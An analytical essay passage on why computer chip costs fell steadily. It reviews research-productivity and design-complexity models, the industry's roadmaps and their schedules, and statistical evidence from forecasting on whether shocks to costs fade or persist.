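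"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth in chips as the yearly percentage increase in transistors on a processor, which it puts at a stable 35 per cent from 1971 to 2014. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over the same period, so growth per researcher must have fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. According to the blog Nintil, the paper takes the optimistic view that progress has continued at its usual pace, then examines what that pace has required, for instance in research spending.

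An 18-fold rise over 43 years is growth of about 7 per cent a year. Since the number of transistors doubled roughly every two years, each doubling required about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. A simple equation with this property is

g = kS/A^β

where g is the growth rate of the number of transistors A, S is the number of researchers, k is a constant and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. For g to stay constant, S must grow at the rate βg. With S growing by 0.067 a year in logarithms and g at 0.35, β is about 0.19.

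If effort stopped growing and S stayed at its 2014 level, then under the equation the doubling time would lengthen from two years to 3.3 years after one decade and 4.6 years after two decades. Progress would slow gradually, and the change would be hard to see on a long chart for the first few years.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that the finding follows from how the economists define an idea, as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold, because the industry added over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971, with only 18 times the researchers. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly questions treating exponential growth as normal. Going from 32 million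 to 64 million times the 1970 density is a much bigger step than the first doubling, so it unsurprisingly needs more people.

These are fair complaints about the word "idea", and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. The complaints matter less for explaining the straight line, which reflects a constant percentage rate of improvement. On either definition of "idea", the industry kept up that rate only while its research effort multiplied.

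Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the number of researchers working that year, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that contributes to growth over many years and gradually loses its value. If the number of researchers grew steadily, a fixed delay would make little difference. With growth of 7 per cent a year, a ten-year delay roughly halves the relevant number of researchers at both the start and the end of the period, so the ratio between them stays at 18. But if research effort grew in bursts, the method could attribute progress to the wrong years' research.

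A more serious problem for any theory of this kind is that costs sometimes fall exponentially without an exponentially growing input. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* cites work by Christopher Magee and others, who found such falls in fields where the yearly number of patents had not grown exponentially. This suggests that steady growth in inventive effort may not always be necessary, although patents measure effort too crudely for the finding to refute the research account.

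Bloom and colleagues also measured transistors per chip, not what a buyer pays for computing. Their result covers the effort that went into denser chips but not factory costs, markups or improvements in design. It also cannot predict what happens when a different technology takes over. Guzey and colleagues point out that a similar study of vacuum tubes would have revealed nothing about transistors.

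Research and production may be parts of the same explanation. Lafond and colleagues discuss a study by Gavin Sinclair and his co-authors of a chemical company's products, in which cost followed cumulative production most closely where the company had run research projects on the manufacturing process. Sinclair and his co-authors argue that a company has more to gain from cutting the cost of something it expects to make in large quantities. Cost would then fall as experience grows because high production makes research worthwhile.

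### Why technologies improve at different rates

The learning and research theories each have a parameter that must be estimated from data, w in Wright's law and β in the research equation. Neither theory explains why its parameter implies fast progress in chips and slow progress in other goods. Models of design complexity try to derive the rate of improvement from how a product's parts depend on one another.

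In a 2011 model by James McNerney and colleagues, engineers improve a product by trial and error. Changing one part affects others, so an attempt succeeds only if the affected parts get better as a group. The more parts have to change together, the less likely an attempt is to succeed.

A simplified version shows how this leads to Wright's law. Suppose that d parts have to change together, that each attempt gives every one of them a new cost drawn at random between 0 and 1, and that the engineers keep the new design only if its total cost is below the current total s. When s is less than 1, the chance of success is

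s^d/d!

With s = 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds if a part can change on its own, but only one in 6,000 if three parts have to change together. A successful attempt lowers the total by s/(d + 1) on average. Multiplying the two gives the average fall in cost per attempt:

s^(d+1)/(d + 1)!

As the cost falls, improvements become both rarer and smaller. If m is the number of attempts so far, solving for s shows that after many attempts it is proportional to

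m^(−1/d)

This is Wright's law with w = 1/d and attempts in place of units produced. Doubling the number of attempts lowers the cost by 50 per cent if the parts are independent, by 21 per cent if three must change together and by 7 per cent if ten must.

The model explains why progress gets harder and why the exponent differs between products, but not why progress should be exponential in time. If engineers made the same number of attempts every year, the cost would fall more and more slowly. For the cost to fall exponentially, the number of attempts per year must grow exponentially. This might happen because each unit produced gives engineers a chance to try something, or because firms keep hiring engineers.

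*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, by Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee, tries to explain why technologies improve exponentially, at rates ranging from 3 to 65 per cent a year across different domains. In their model, inventors create new working ideas by combining existing ones, often by analogy. The Wright brothers, for example, compared flying to riding a bicycle, which the rider has to keep balancing, and took the idea of adjusting the wing tips from birds. Each new idea adds to the stock available for later combinations, which produces the exponential growth.

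Combining ideas does not by itself guarantee exponential growth. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs and two hundred can form 19,900, so if inventors tried a fixed share of all pairs, the number of ideas would grow faster than exponentially. The growth rate stays constant only if the number of successful combinations remains proportional to the number of ideas. Useful combinations can also run out, so Basnet and Magee assume that science keeps supplying fundamentally new ideas. Part of the explanation therefore lies outside their model.

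They attribute the differences between domains to how much a product's parts interact, as in McNerney's model, and how strongly its performance responds to a change in the design. For example, making a chip's components 29 per cent shorter and narrower doubles the number that fit. If performance instead rose in inverse proportion to length, the same reduction would improve it by 41 per cent.

Both properties favour chips. The engineer Daniel Whitney, whose work Basnet and Magee draw on, argued that designers can divide a product that processes information into nearly independent parts more easily than one that carries power. In a power system, the part that sends energy has to match the part that receives it, and many components have to do several jobs to keep the machine a reasonable size. This plausibly explains why computers have improved so much faster than engines.

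Whitney's list of unwanted interactions also includes the waste heat of computers. Heat from each part of a chip limits how hard the other parts can run, so the theory fits the stall in clock speeds. But explanations like this are easy to find after the event. To test the model properly, researchers would have to measure the interactions and the response to design changes before predicting the rate of improvement. Basnet and Magee call for further research to check the model's predictions independently.

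### Why the inputs kept growing

These theories mostly explain one exponential trend by another. They attribute the steady fall in costs to steady growth in production, research or the stock of ideas, which raises the question of why those grew.

Falling prices are part of the answer. In Nordhaus's model, lower cost raises sales, and higher sales add to experience, which lowers cost again. The logarithm of cost then falls each year by

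(a + wd)/(1 − wη)

With w = 0.32, outside progress of a = 0.05 and demand growth of d = 0.10, cost falls by about 8 per cent a year if buyers ignore the price (η = 0), 11 per cent if η is 1 and 20 per cent if η is 2. If η is above about 3.1, there is no steady rate, because each round of the loop is stronger than the last and progress keeps accelerating. The loop can therefore turn modest growth into rapid, steady improvement, but the rate is sensitive to how buyers respond to prices. The model doesn't explain why that response should have stayed the same while the main customers changed from government offices to households and then to data centres.

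The same feedback could have funded the growing research effort. In the 38 years of transistor data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, the logarithm of price fell by an average of 0.498 a year, while that of output rose by 0.585. The logarithm of revenue, which is price times output, therefore rose by about 0.087 a year, or 9 per cent annual growth. The number of researchers grew at a similar rate, 7 per cent a year, in the study by Bloom and colleagues. The periods may not match, and the similarity could be a coincidence, but we would expect it if chip makers spent a fairly stable share of their revenue on research.

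Output grew by only about 1.17 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in price, including any growth in demand unrelated to price. If output had grown by less than 1 per cent, revenue would have shrunk as transistors got cheaper, and the industry would have had less money each year for research that was becoming more expensive.

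## Did the chip industry keep the trend steady by planning for it?

To start using a new manufacturing process, a chip maker needs other companies to supply machines that print finer patterns, materials that work with those machines, and software for designing smaller circuits. It also needs customers with designs ready to manufacture. All of these companies have to start spending money years in advance. A supplier risks losing sales to a rival if it finishes late, or tying up money in a product nobody can use yet if it finishes early. The companies could all use Moore's law as a shared schedule, and many people in the industry think it held largely because companies planned around it.

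### How a forecast can fulfil itself

Chris Mack argues in IEEE Spectrum that nothing about Moore's law was inevitable. He says it began as an observation about a young industry and became a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because any company that didn't keep up with it risked falling behind its competitors. Moore agreed with that description, according to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. Flamm's *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004) suggests that through the 1980s firms kept to the timetable because they expected their competitors to do so, not necessarily because that pace was the most profitable in itself.

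Suppose a toolmaker can develop a machine for the next generation of chips in three years for $100 million, or in two years for $130 million. It will sell $200 million worth of machines if they are ready when chip makers start production, and none if they are late.

| Toolmaker's choice | Profit if production starts in year 3 | Profit if production starts in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year development | $100 million | −$100 million |
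| Two-year development | $70 million | $70 million |

If everyone else is working towards year 3, hurrying costs the toolmaker $30 million, because nobody can use its machine before the rest of the production line is ready. If everyone else is working towards year 2, it has to hurry to avoid a loss. Each company has reason to follow the timetable it expects the others to follow, so a credible announcement could move the whole industry from one to the other. But the faster timetable will fail, whatever companies believe, if engineers can't build the machine in two years.

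### From workshops to an international roadmap

The industry wrote down its timetable fairly late. American chip makers were losing ground to Japanese competitors when they formed the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987, with a planned budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe the planning that followed. After SEMATECH workshops in 1987 and 1988, participants at a government-backed meeting in 1991 considered how to make a one-gigabit memory chip by 2000, about a generation ahead of forecasts. In November 1992, Moore chaired a meeting in Irving, Texas, where about 200 people from industry, universities and government gathered to draw up a broader plan for the next 15 years.

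This first national roadmap set targets for future generations of chips. The smallest features were to shrink from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.1 in 2007, and memory chips were to grow from 16 megabits to 16 gigabits. The cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon was to fall from $4.00 to $3.50. Eleven working groups identified what each field needed to meet these targets, and the plan divided the processing cost among them, with 35 per cent for lithography. The participants also concluded that the industry's investment was unbalanced between manufacturing and areas such as design, testing and packaging. SEMATECH started projects in those areas in 1993.

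The 1994 edition assumed that the number of components on a chip would keep quadrupling every three years until 2010. Many experts doubted it, but according to Spencer and Seidel "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon". So the planners kept the existing rate partly because they could not agree on a slower one.

The planning became international after 1997. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* dates the first International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) to 1998, with full revisions in odd-numbered years until 2013. Experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States took part. The roadmap did not commit companies to making anything. ITRS's *More Moore* (2015), a chapter of the last edition, says in a notice that the roadmap is for technology assessment only.

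That edition came out in July 2016. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* (2016) said industry leaders had decided to end the roadmap because research needs were changing. The process had already been weakening, as Intel and others had reportedly withdrawn around 2012 (Flamm, *Measuring Moore's Law*, 2020). The engineering association IEEE had announced a successor in May 2016, according to Semiconductor Digest. That successor, in its *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2020 Edition*, also covers data centres and quantum computing.

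### Did the pace change after the roadmaps began?

A new generation of manufacturing technology arrived about every three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, and about every two years after that. Each generation halved the area of a transistor. If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays constant, the cost of a transistor falls by 21 per cent a year on the three-year cycle and by 29 per cent a year on the two-year cycle. After a decade, a dollar buys ten times as many transistors on the slower cycle and 32 times as many on the faster one.

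The timing fits the claim that planning mattered, since SEMATECH had made a shorter cycle one of its aims in 1992. *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2006) also concludes that costs fell faster in the mid-1990s probably because technology was advancing faster, although changes in markups affected prices too.

But the national roadmaps of 1992 and 1994 assumed three-year intervals between generations, and the industry had begun to speed up before the 1997 edition adopted two-year intervals. Flamm notes in his 2004 paper that American firms also faced growing competition from Korea and Taiwan. In his 2020 paper, he adds that Intel was catching up. Intel had left the memory business in 1985, and by 1991 its manufacturing was three years behind the DRAM makers'. It then moved to a new generation every two years until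 it drew level in 1997. Because there is only one such acceleration to study, it is hard to tell how much of it the roadmap caused.

Planning also explains only part of what happened to prices. Flamm estimated that the two-year cycle and the usual improvements in chip design could keep the cost of a component falling by about 41 per cent a year. In the late 1990s, quality-adjusted prices for memory chips and microprocessors fell by more than 60 per cent a year. He attributed the difference to temporary influences such as fluctuations in demand and stronger competition.

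If companies simply followed the roadmap, their dates should match it. The next table compares the dates in the 1994 edition, as reported by Spencer and Seidel, with those in Flamm's two papers.

| Feature size in the roadmap | Planned date | Actual date | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nanometres | 1998 | 1997 | 1 |
| 180 nanometres | 2001 | 1999 | 2 |
| 130 nanometres | 2004 | 2001 | 3 |
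| 100 nanometres | 2007 | 2004 (Intel, 90 nanometres) | 3 |
| 70 nanometres | 2010 | 2006 (Intel, 65 nanometres) | 4 |

The planned dates refer to the first shipments of DRAM, and the last two actual dates to Intel processors, so the comparison is approximate. Still, the industry was clearly ahead of the plan. The planners made the same mistake in later editions. In 1999 they planned for a return to a longer cycle, but the next generation arrived after two years. Around 2000 they again expected three-year intervals after 2005, but Intel kept to roughly two years until 2014. Publishing the dates may have encouraged companies to move faster, because each could see when its rivals expected to be ready and therefore what date it had to beat.

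### Steady progress without a roadmap

Planning around Moore's law cannot explain progress before 1965. Memory chips also kept to their three-year cycle for more than 15 years before the first national roadmap, although informal expectations might explain that regularity.

Solar modules are a useful comparison because their makers had no similar timetable for most of the industry's history. In the data on 51 products discussed earlier, volatility was about 1.3 times the drift for solar modules and about half the drift for transistors. Transistor prices varied more from year to year than solar module prices, but they look smoother on a long chart because they fell so much faster. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that planning reduced the size of shocks.

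Planning could not keep every measure on course, either. The industry's 2002 projection of clock speeds was far too high, even though companies had a strong incentive to meet it because faster processors were easy to sell.

### Tuomi's view: unusual demand

Tuomi denies that Moore's law drove the industry. He disputes the data and also argues that chip makers benefited from very unusual economic conditions. Whenever their market was close to saturation, someone outside the industry created a new one. The first new markets were digital clocks and calculators, followed by larger computers, the IBM PC in the 1980s and the web in the 1990s. New software needed more processing power and memory, so customers had a reason to replace machines that still worked.

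The microprocessor helped too. In the 1960s, chip makers had struggled with the cost of designing hundreds of different parts that each sold in tiny quantities. A general-purpose processor could do many jobs, and the people who built systems and wrote software bore most of the cost of adapting it to each one.

This explains how companies could afford to keep to the timetable, which the self-fulfilling prophecy account only assumes. The slump of 1984–85 supports Tuomi's argument. According to Moore, demand was about a third of what customers had predicted. Intel had a leading design for the next generation of DRAM, but it would have had to spend an estimated $400 million on new facilities to win a significant share of the market. Nobody was making money from DRAM, so Intel left the business. Moore was one of Intel's leaders, and even he did not think his law justified the investment.

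Yet Tuomi's own history shows that expectations mattered. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce, who later founded Intel with Moore, offered Fairchild's integrated circuits for much less than they cost to make, because he expected the cost to fall quickly. Tuomi says this became standard practice in the industry. Low prices attracted buyers, and the sales helped pay for the improvements Noyce had counted on. Tuomi is right that belief in the law was not enough, but he goes too far in saying it was not a driver at all. Growing demand paid for the investment, and a shared timetable made it less risky.

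### When a shared plan fails

A common timetable can make firms follow nearly the same path, even if each is trying to beat the others. Suppose a new process depends on ten new technologies, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready on time. The chance that all ten are ready is about 35 per cent. If firms use a roadmap to identify problems early enough to raise each chance to 99 per cent, the chance that all ten are ready rises to about 90 per cent.

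When one of the ten fails, however, every firm that was relying on it is late. This is a common shock, so averaging over firms does not remove it. For example, Mack recalls that the industry had expected extreme ultraviolet lithography as early as 2004, but it was still not ready in 2015. Chip makers had to print the finest patterns in two steps with older machines, which took twice as long.

The industry also planned to move to wafers 450 millimetres across at the 22-nanometre generation. Larger wafers had offset rising processing costs in the past, but the industry never made this change. Intel's figures, which Flamm analyses in his 2020 paper, show the cost of processing a given area of silicon rising 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014. Transistors still became 89 per cent cheaper over that period because so many more fitted into the same area. Flamm is suspicious because the figures show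 the area of a transistor shrinking by the same percentage in each of five generations. He thinks Intel may have estimated the area from a trend instead of measuring it.

Intel's next process broke the pattern, even though the company had publicly promoted a regular schedule since 2007. Under this schedule, called "tick-tock", Intel would introduce a new manufacturing process one year and a new processor design the next. It introduced its 14-nanometre process in 2014, so the 10-nanometre process should have followed in 2016. Intel officially abandoned tick-tock in its 2016 annual report. By the time of Flamm's paper, it was projecting its 10-nanometre products for late 2019 at the earliest, about five years after the 14-nanometre process.

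The delay did not stop the whole industry, because TSMC was following its own schedule. By early 2017 TSMC was reportedly making chips for Apple with a process it also called 10-nanometre. However, the labels were no longer comparable between companies, and many in the industry considered TSMC's process only half a step beyond Intel's existing one.

### Leaving the leading edge

Rising costs made it harder for manufacturers and their customers to keep up with the roadmap, which could set dates for new processes but could not ensure that customers would buy them. Flamm cites estimates that designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million for the 90-nanometre generation in 2004 and about $270 million for the 16/14-nanometre generation in 2014. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre generation and stayed with 28 nanometres for five years, while chip designers were complaining that newer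 transistors were no longer cheaper.

The American manufacturer GlobalFoundries planned to skip the 10-nanometre generation and go straight to 7 nanometres, but it gave up that process in 2018. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now make the most advanced logic chips. All the Japanese DRAM producers and most of the Taiwanese ones had left the market by the time of Flamm's 2020 paper. A Bank of Korea index of DRAM export prices fell by 38 per cent a year from 2005 to 2011, but rose by about 2 per cent a year over the next five years. Weaker competition may have contributed, but memory was also becoming harder to shrink, and the index does not separate the two effects.

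With so few manufacturers, the industry has less need for a committee to set dates, but it also has fewer alternatives if one manufacturer fails. When Intel was late, chip designers could turn to TSMC, but a similar delay at TSMC today would affect most of them.

### Product schedules in place of the roadmap

Much of the coordination now happens through schedules that individual companies publish. TSMC's schedule, described earlier, includes A14 in 2028 and A13 in 2029. At its developer conference in March 2025, Nvidia said it would release a new or upgraded AI processor every year, with Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Memory makers and data-centre builders can plan around these dates, much as equipment makers once planned around the ITRS.

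These schedules cover only the next three or four years, while the ITRS covered the next 15 and listed unsolved problems. They also set no targets for what computing will cost buyers. The 1994 roadmap set a target for the cost per transistor in each generation, but Nvidia can launch a processor on time and charge as much as buyers will pay.

A company can also keep to its launch schedule by making each generation a smaller improvement, as TSMC has done, so regular launches are poor evidence that price-performance is still improving at its old rate.

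## Do departures from the trend fade or last?

A chip maker that plans by the calendar may finish one generation late and still aim for the original date of the next. If it succeeds, its costs return to the old trend line, and a chart covering many years shows only a small bump. Under Wright's law, a departure from the trend can fade or last. In the earlier example of a 30 per cent slump in output, costs stayed above their old path permanently unless production caught up.

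How cost behaves after a bad year is therefore evidence about the trend. If cost returns to its old line, as in the trend-stationary model, the trend is a fixed path that no single year's events can move. Jurvetson's belief that the pace is independent of the economy fits this model best. If the shock is permanent, as in the random walk with drift, the line on the chart is only a summary of how the shocks happened to add up.

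The two models also start their forecasts from different points, the trend line for a fixed path and the latest cost for a random walk. Past data can show which starting point would have given more accurate forecasts.

### Forecasting from the past

Farmer and Lafond ran this kind of test on pooled data, because many of their records covered only 15 or 20 years, too few to settle the question for any one technology. They began with 66 technologies, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Of these, 39 are chemicals and metals, such as polystyrene and aluminium, and only four are hardware: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes.

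Their method, hindcasting, treats a past year as the present and forecasts later years using only earlier data. Suppose a product's cost fell from $100 to $25 over five years. The logarithm of the cost changed by an average of ln(0.25)/5 = −0.277 a year, so the forecast for three years later is 25 × e^(−0.832), or $10.88. If the actual cost was $13, the error in logarithms is 0.18. They divided each error by the volatility of the same five yearly changes, so that a miss counts for less when a product's cost is erratic. They repeated this for every possible starting year and up to twenty years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

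The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average than a fixed trend line, especially over short horizons, where the current cost's distance from the line matters most. Béla Nagy and his co-authors had fitted fixed lines to similar data in 2013, and their short-term forecasts were less accurate on average than the random walk's.

### The two parts of the forecast error

If cost really follows a random walk, the error of a forecast τ years ahead is

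E = τ(μ − μ̂) + n₁ + n₂ + … + n_τ

where μ is the true drift, μ̂ is the drift estimated from the last m yearly changes, and the n terms are the future shocks. Nobody can forecast the shocks, and their variances add up to τK², where K is the volatility. The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m. Any mistake in it repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the total is

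Var(E) = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Accumulated shocks cause most of the forecast error until the forecast extends further ahead than the data extend back, after which uncertainty about the drift becomes the larger source.

With a volatility of 0.15, 20 years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 5) = 0.34, and the standard deviation is 0.58. The 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, which is a factor of 3.1. A $100 forecast therefore has a range of about $32 to $312. For a trend-stationary series that scatters by 0.15 around a known line, the 95 per cent range would be $75 to $134, a factor of 1.34 either way.

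A forecaster would normally have to estimate the line as well, but that widens the range only a little:

| Years ahead | Random walk, drift estimated from 20 changes | Share of squared error due to the drift | Fixed line, estimated from 20 years | Fixed line, known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.35 | 5% | 1.38 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 20% | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 33% | 1.45 | 1.34 |
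| 20 | 6.4 | 50% | 1.57 | 1.34 |

These ranges assume that the forecaster knows the volatility. The hindcasts estimate it from only five yearly changes. When errors are divided by this estimate instead of the true volatility, their expected square doubles and they follow Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve.

### Shocks that grow before they settle

Even after that correction, the actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond therefore allowed each year's change to depend partly on the previous year's shock:

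yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here yₜ is the logarithm of cost, vₜ is the new shock, and θ is the fraction of last year's shock that is added again this year. At θ = −1, every shock disappears after a year and the series is trend-stationary. At θ = 0, every shock persists in full, as in the simple random walk. If θ is positive, each shock grows the following year and then stays at that size. They found that 0.63 matched the errors best. At that value, a shock that raises cost by 22 per cent this year leaves it 39 per cent above its old path from next year onwards.

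The error variance becomes K²A*/(1 + θ²), where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

In the example of a forecast ten years ahead, this widens the range from a factor of 3.1 to a factor of 4.6.

If the model is right, the errors for all technologies and horizons should follow the same Student distribution once each is divided by its predicted size. The actual errors came close to this. To see how much deviation chance alone would produce, Farmer and Lafond simulated their whole dataset 10,000 times. With θ = 0.63, between 16 and 21 per cent of the simulations deviated more than the real data did, depending on how they measured the deviation. With θ = 0.25, about 1 per cent or fewer did. The errors also grew with the horizon in nearly the same way when they removed half of the technologies at random. At horizons beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than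 forecast, although few records are long enough to check this.

The θ of 0.63 is less certain than the finding that shocks do not quickly reverse. Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors, so some of the agreement is built in, although a single value had to fit twenty horizons. When they estimated θ separately for each technology and left out eight extreme values, the average was only 0.27. Many of the records are yearly average prices, and averaging makes successive changes correlated. For a pure random walk, the correlation is about 0.25, which corresponds to a θ of 0.27. The match may be a coincidence, because the individual estimates vary widely, but it suggests that shocks may only appear to grow because of the averaging. Changes in the drift could account for some of the remaining error.

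Five of the eight values that Farmer and Lafond left out were −1, which is what a trend-stationary series would give. They took extreme values as a sign of estimation problems. That is plausible, since none of the five records is longer than 18 years and short records often give −1 by chance, but excluding these values removes the cases that best support a fixed trend line. The five records are for paraxylene, phenol, carbon black, sorbitol and Japanese beer, none of which is computing hardware.

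### How computing hardware compares

The hardware series are very volatile, but they also improved much faster than nearly everything else. In the table, the yearly fall, the volatility and θ come from Farmer and Lafond. The other columns give forecasts for the next ten years, assuming the same drift and volatility continue.

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost | Volatility | θ | Expected gain in ten years | 95% range, uncorrelated shocks | 95% range, θ = 0.63 |
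|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 0.24 | 0.19 | 148-fold | factor of 5 | factor of 10 |
| DRAM | 37 | 36% | 0.38 | 0.14 | 90-fold | 14 | 36 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 0.32 | −0.15 | 330-fold | 12 | 27 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 30% | 0.29 | 0.37 | 37-fold | 11 | 26 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.7-fold | 2.9 | 4.2 |

A DRAM forecast could be wrong by a factor of 36, but even at the high-price end of the forecast range, memory would become about 2.5 times cheaper. A much smaller error in the solar forecast could cancel out the expected fall in price. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 per cent chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

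Across all 53 technologies, volatility was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. By this rule, volatility is 1.8 times the rate of improvement for a product that improves by 0.02 a year in logarithms, but 0.8 times for one that improves by 0.5 a year. The contrast between transistors and solar modules, described earlier, is therefore part of a wider pattern. Transistors had a volatility of 0.24, below the 0.40 that the rule implies, and DRAM was about as volatile as expected. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect such a relationship. They suggest that faster progress might amplify fluctuations, or that investors might have to accept more risk to get it.

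The reported forecast errors combine all technologies, so they do not show whether the model worked better for chips than for chemicals. None of the four hardware estimates of θ is close to −1, which is evidence that shocks to hardware costs do not disappear within a year.

### A slow return is harder to rule out

Shocks could also fade over a decade. Suppose a tenth of any departure from a fixed line disappeared each year, so half was gone after 6.6 years. Successive yearly changes would then have a correlation of only −0.05, and the estimated θ would be close to zero, as it would be for a random walk.

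The difference would barely show in the hindcasts either. The next table gives the expected squared error, in units of K² and before the correction for estimated volatility, when a forecaster estimates the drift from five yearly changes.

| Behaviour of shocks | Ten years ahead | Twenty years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Disappear after one year | 7 | 21 |
| Fade by a tenth each year | 28 | 89 |
| Never fade | 30 | 100 |

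Farmer and Lafond's results are strong evidence against shocks that disappear after a year, but almost no evidence against shocks that fade slowly. They estimate the drift from only five yearly changes, and the error in that estimate causes most of the forecast error at long horizons. Using 16 changes would separate the two cases better, with squared errors of 30 and 45 at twenty years, but only five of the 53 technologies have the 37 years of data this requires. Two are computing technologies (transistors and DRAM), and the others are milk, aluminium and magnesium.

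Unit-root tests, the standard tests for permanent shocks, have the same difficulty. With 15 yearly observations, the estimated fraction of a departure that fades each year has a standard error of about 0.11, larger than the 0.1 in the example. Failing to find a return to the line in such a short record is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

Longer records do not always show whether departures from a trend fade or last. In 1982 the economists Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 American economic series for permanent shocks. *Standing on the Shoulders of Machine Learning* (2021) reanalysed them with a combination of tests and classified six, including consumer prices and real wages, as trend-stationary, meaning that departures fade. This contradicted most earlier research. For two series, the classification depended on how serious the analyst considered each kind of mistake.

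*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* tested whether costs return to a different line, the Wright's law relationship between cost and cumulative production. If departures from that line are temporary, cost should stay near it however long production continues. The study mostly found no such tendency among its 51 products. In about half of them, errors around the fitted line stayed on the same side for so long that the good fit could have been spurious. The researchers did not treat this as conclusive because their samples were small.

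Lafond's review of these models, *Forecasting technological progress* (Santa Fe Institute Press, 2025), brings together about a decade of work at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford. The main forecasting studies share authors and much of their data, so they are not independent evidence.

Some costs return slowly to a common level. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2025) studied balance-of-system costs, which for a solar plant means everything except the modules. When these costs in one country differed from the global level, the gap closed on a timescale of about five to seven years. Gaps in other factors lasted longer. But the global level could itself follow a random walk. Likewise, a chip maker could catch up with its rivals after a delay without the whole industry returning to a fixed trend.

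### When the trend itself changes

A change in the drift can also look like a series of permanent shocks. Suppose the logarithm of cost falls by exactly 0.5 a year for 15 years and then by 0.2 a year for another 15. The best straight line through all 30 years is off by a factor of about three at both ends and in the middle. Cost is above the line for seven or eight years, below it for about 15, and then above it again. A statistician choosing between one fixed line and a random walk would prefer the random walk, although the series has no random shocks and its rate of decline changed only once.

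Technologies can change course. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, found that the cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. Pollution controls explain at least part of the reversal. The plants' average efficiency rose more than tenfold from less than 3 per cent in their first 80 years, then stayed at 32 to 34 per cent for about half a century. A single average drift would describe neither period of efficiency well. The slowdowns in computing described earlier may be similar breaks.

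Some unit-root tests allow for a break by trying every possible date and choosing the one that gives the strongest evidence against permanent shocks. As *Analysis of Price and Income Elasticities of Energy Demand in Ecuador* (2016) notes, this approach assumes that a series with permanent shocks has no break. An analyst can therefore mistake a random walk whose drift has changed for a series that returns to a trend line with a break in it. A record of 15 or 20 years also has too few observations on either side of a break to estimate two trends reliably.

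Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear breaks in their data. They did not model these breaks, but the measured forecast errors include some of their effect. When they estimated the drift from longer stretches of the past, the errors shrank roughly as the model predicts for a constant drift, up to 16 yearly changes in the main test. If drifts had changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse, so breaks in these records were apparently not frequent or large enough to do that. This result is less reassuring for forecasts of several decades, because most of the records are too short to contain two long periods with different trends.

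Someone who only wants a forecast range for the next ten years may not need to separate breaks from shocks, as long as both continue at their past frequency. The distinction matters more for someone who expects a slowdown to reverse, because a break in the drift moves cost further from the old trend line every year, while a single permanent shock leaves a constant gap.

### Technologies missing from the data

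The researchers chose technologies mainly by whether they could find data. People tend to keep long price records for products that sell for many years, so a design that failed after a few years is unlikely to appear in their data. The Connection Machine and Japan's fifth-generation computers, for example, never became established enough to have a price series comparable to DRAM's.

Farmer and Lafond then removed the 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. This suited their aim of studying improving technologies, but they needed the full record to apply the filter. Someone making a forecast halfway through would not have known which technologies would pass.

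The filter can also make chance look like a trend. If 1,000 products had no true drift, a volatility of 0.15 and 20 yearly changes each on record, about 100 would pass as improving technologies at the 10 per cent significance level. Their costs would appear to have fallen by about 6 per cent a year, but none would be expected to improve further. Hindcasts within the same 20 years would not expose the mistake, because they would test the trend on the data that had made it look significant.

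The absence of failed technologies from the data is not a serious concern for chips. The average improvement is nearly 13 times its standard error for transistors and about seven times for DRAM, so luck cannot explain it. The absence matters more for a new type of hardware, such as an alternative to silicon transistors. The forecast range covers how far costs might stray if the technology survives and keeps improving. The full risk also includes the chance that the technology fails, which cannot be estimated from the 53 records.

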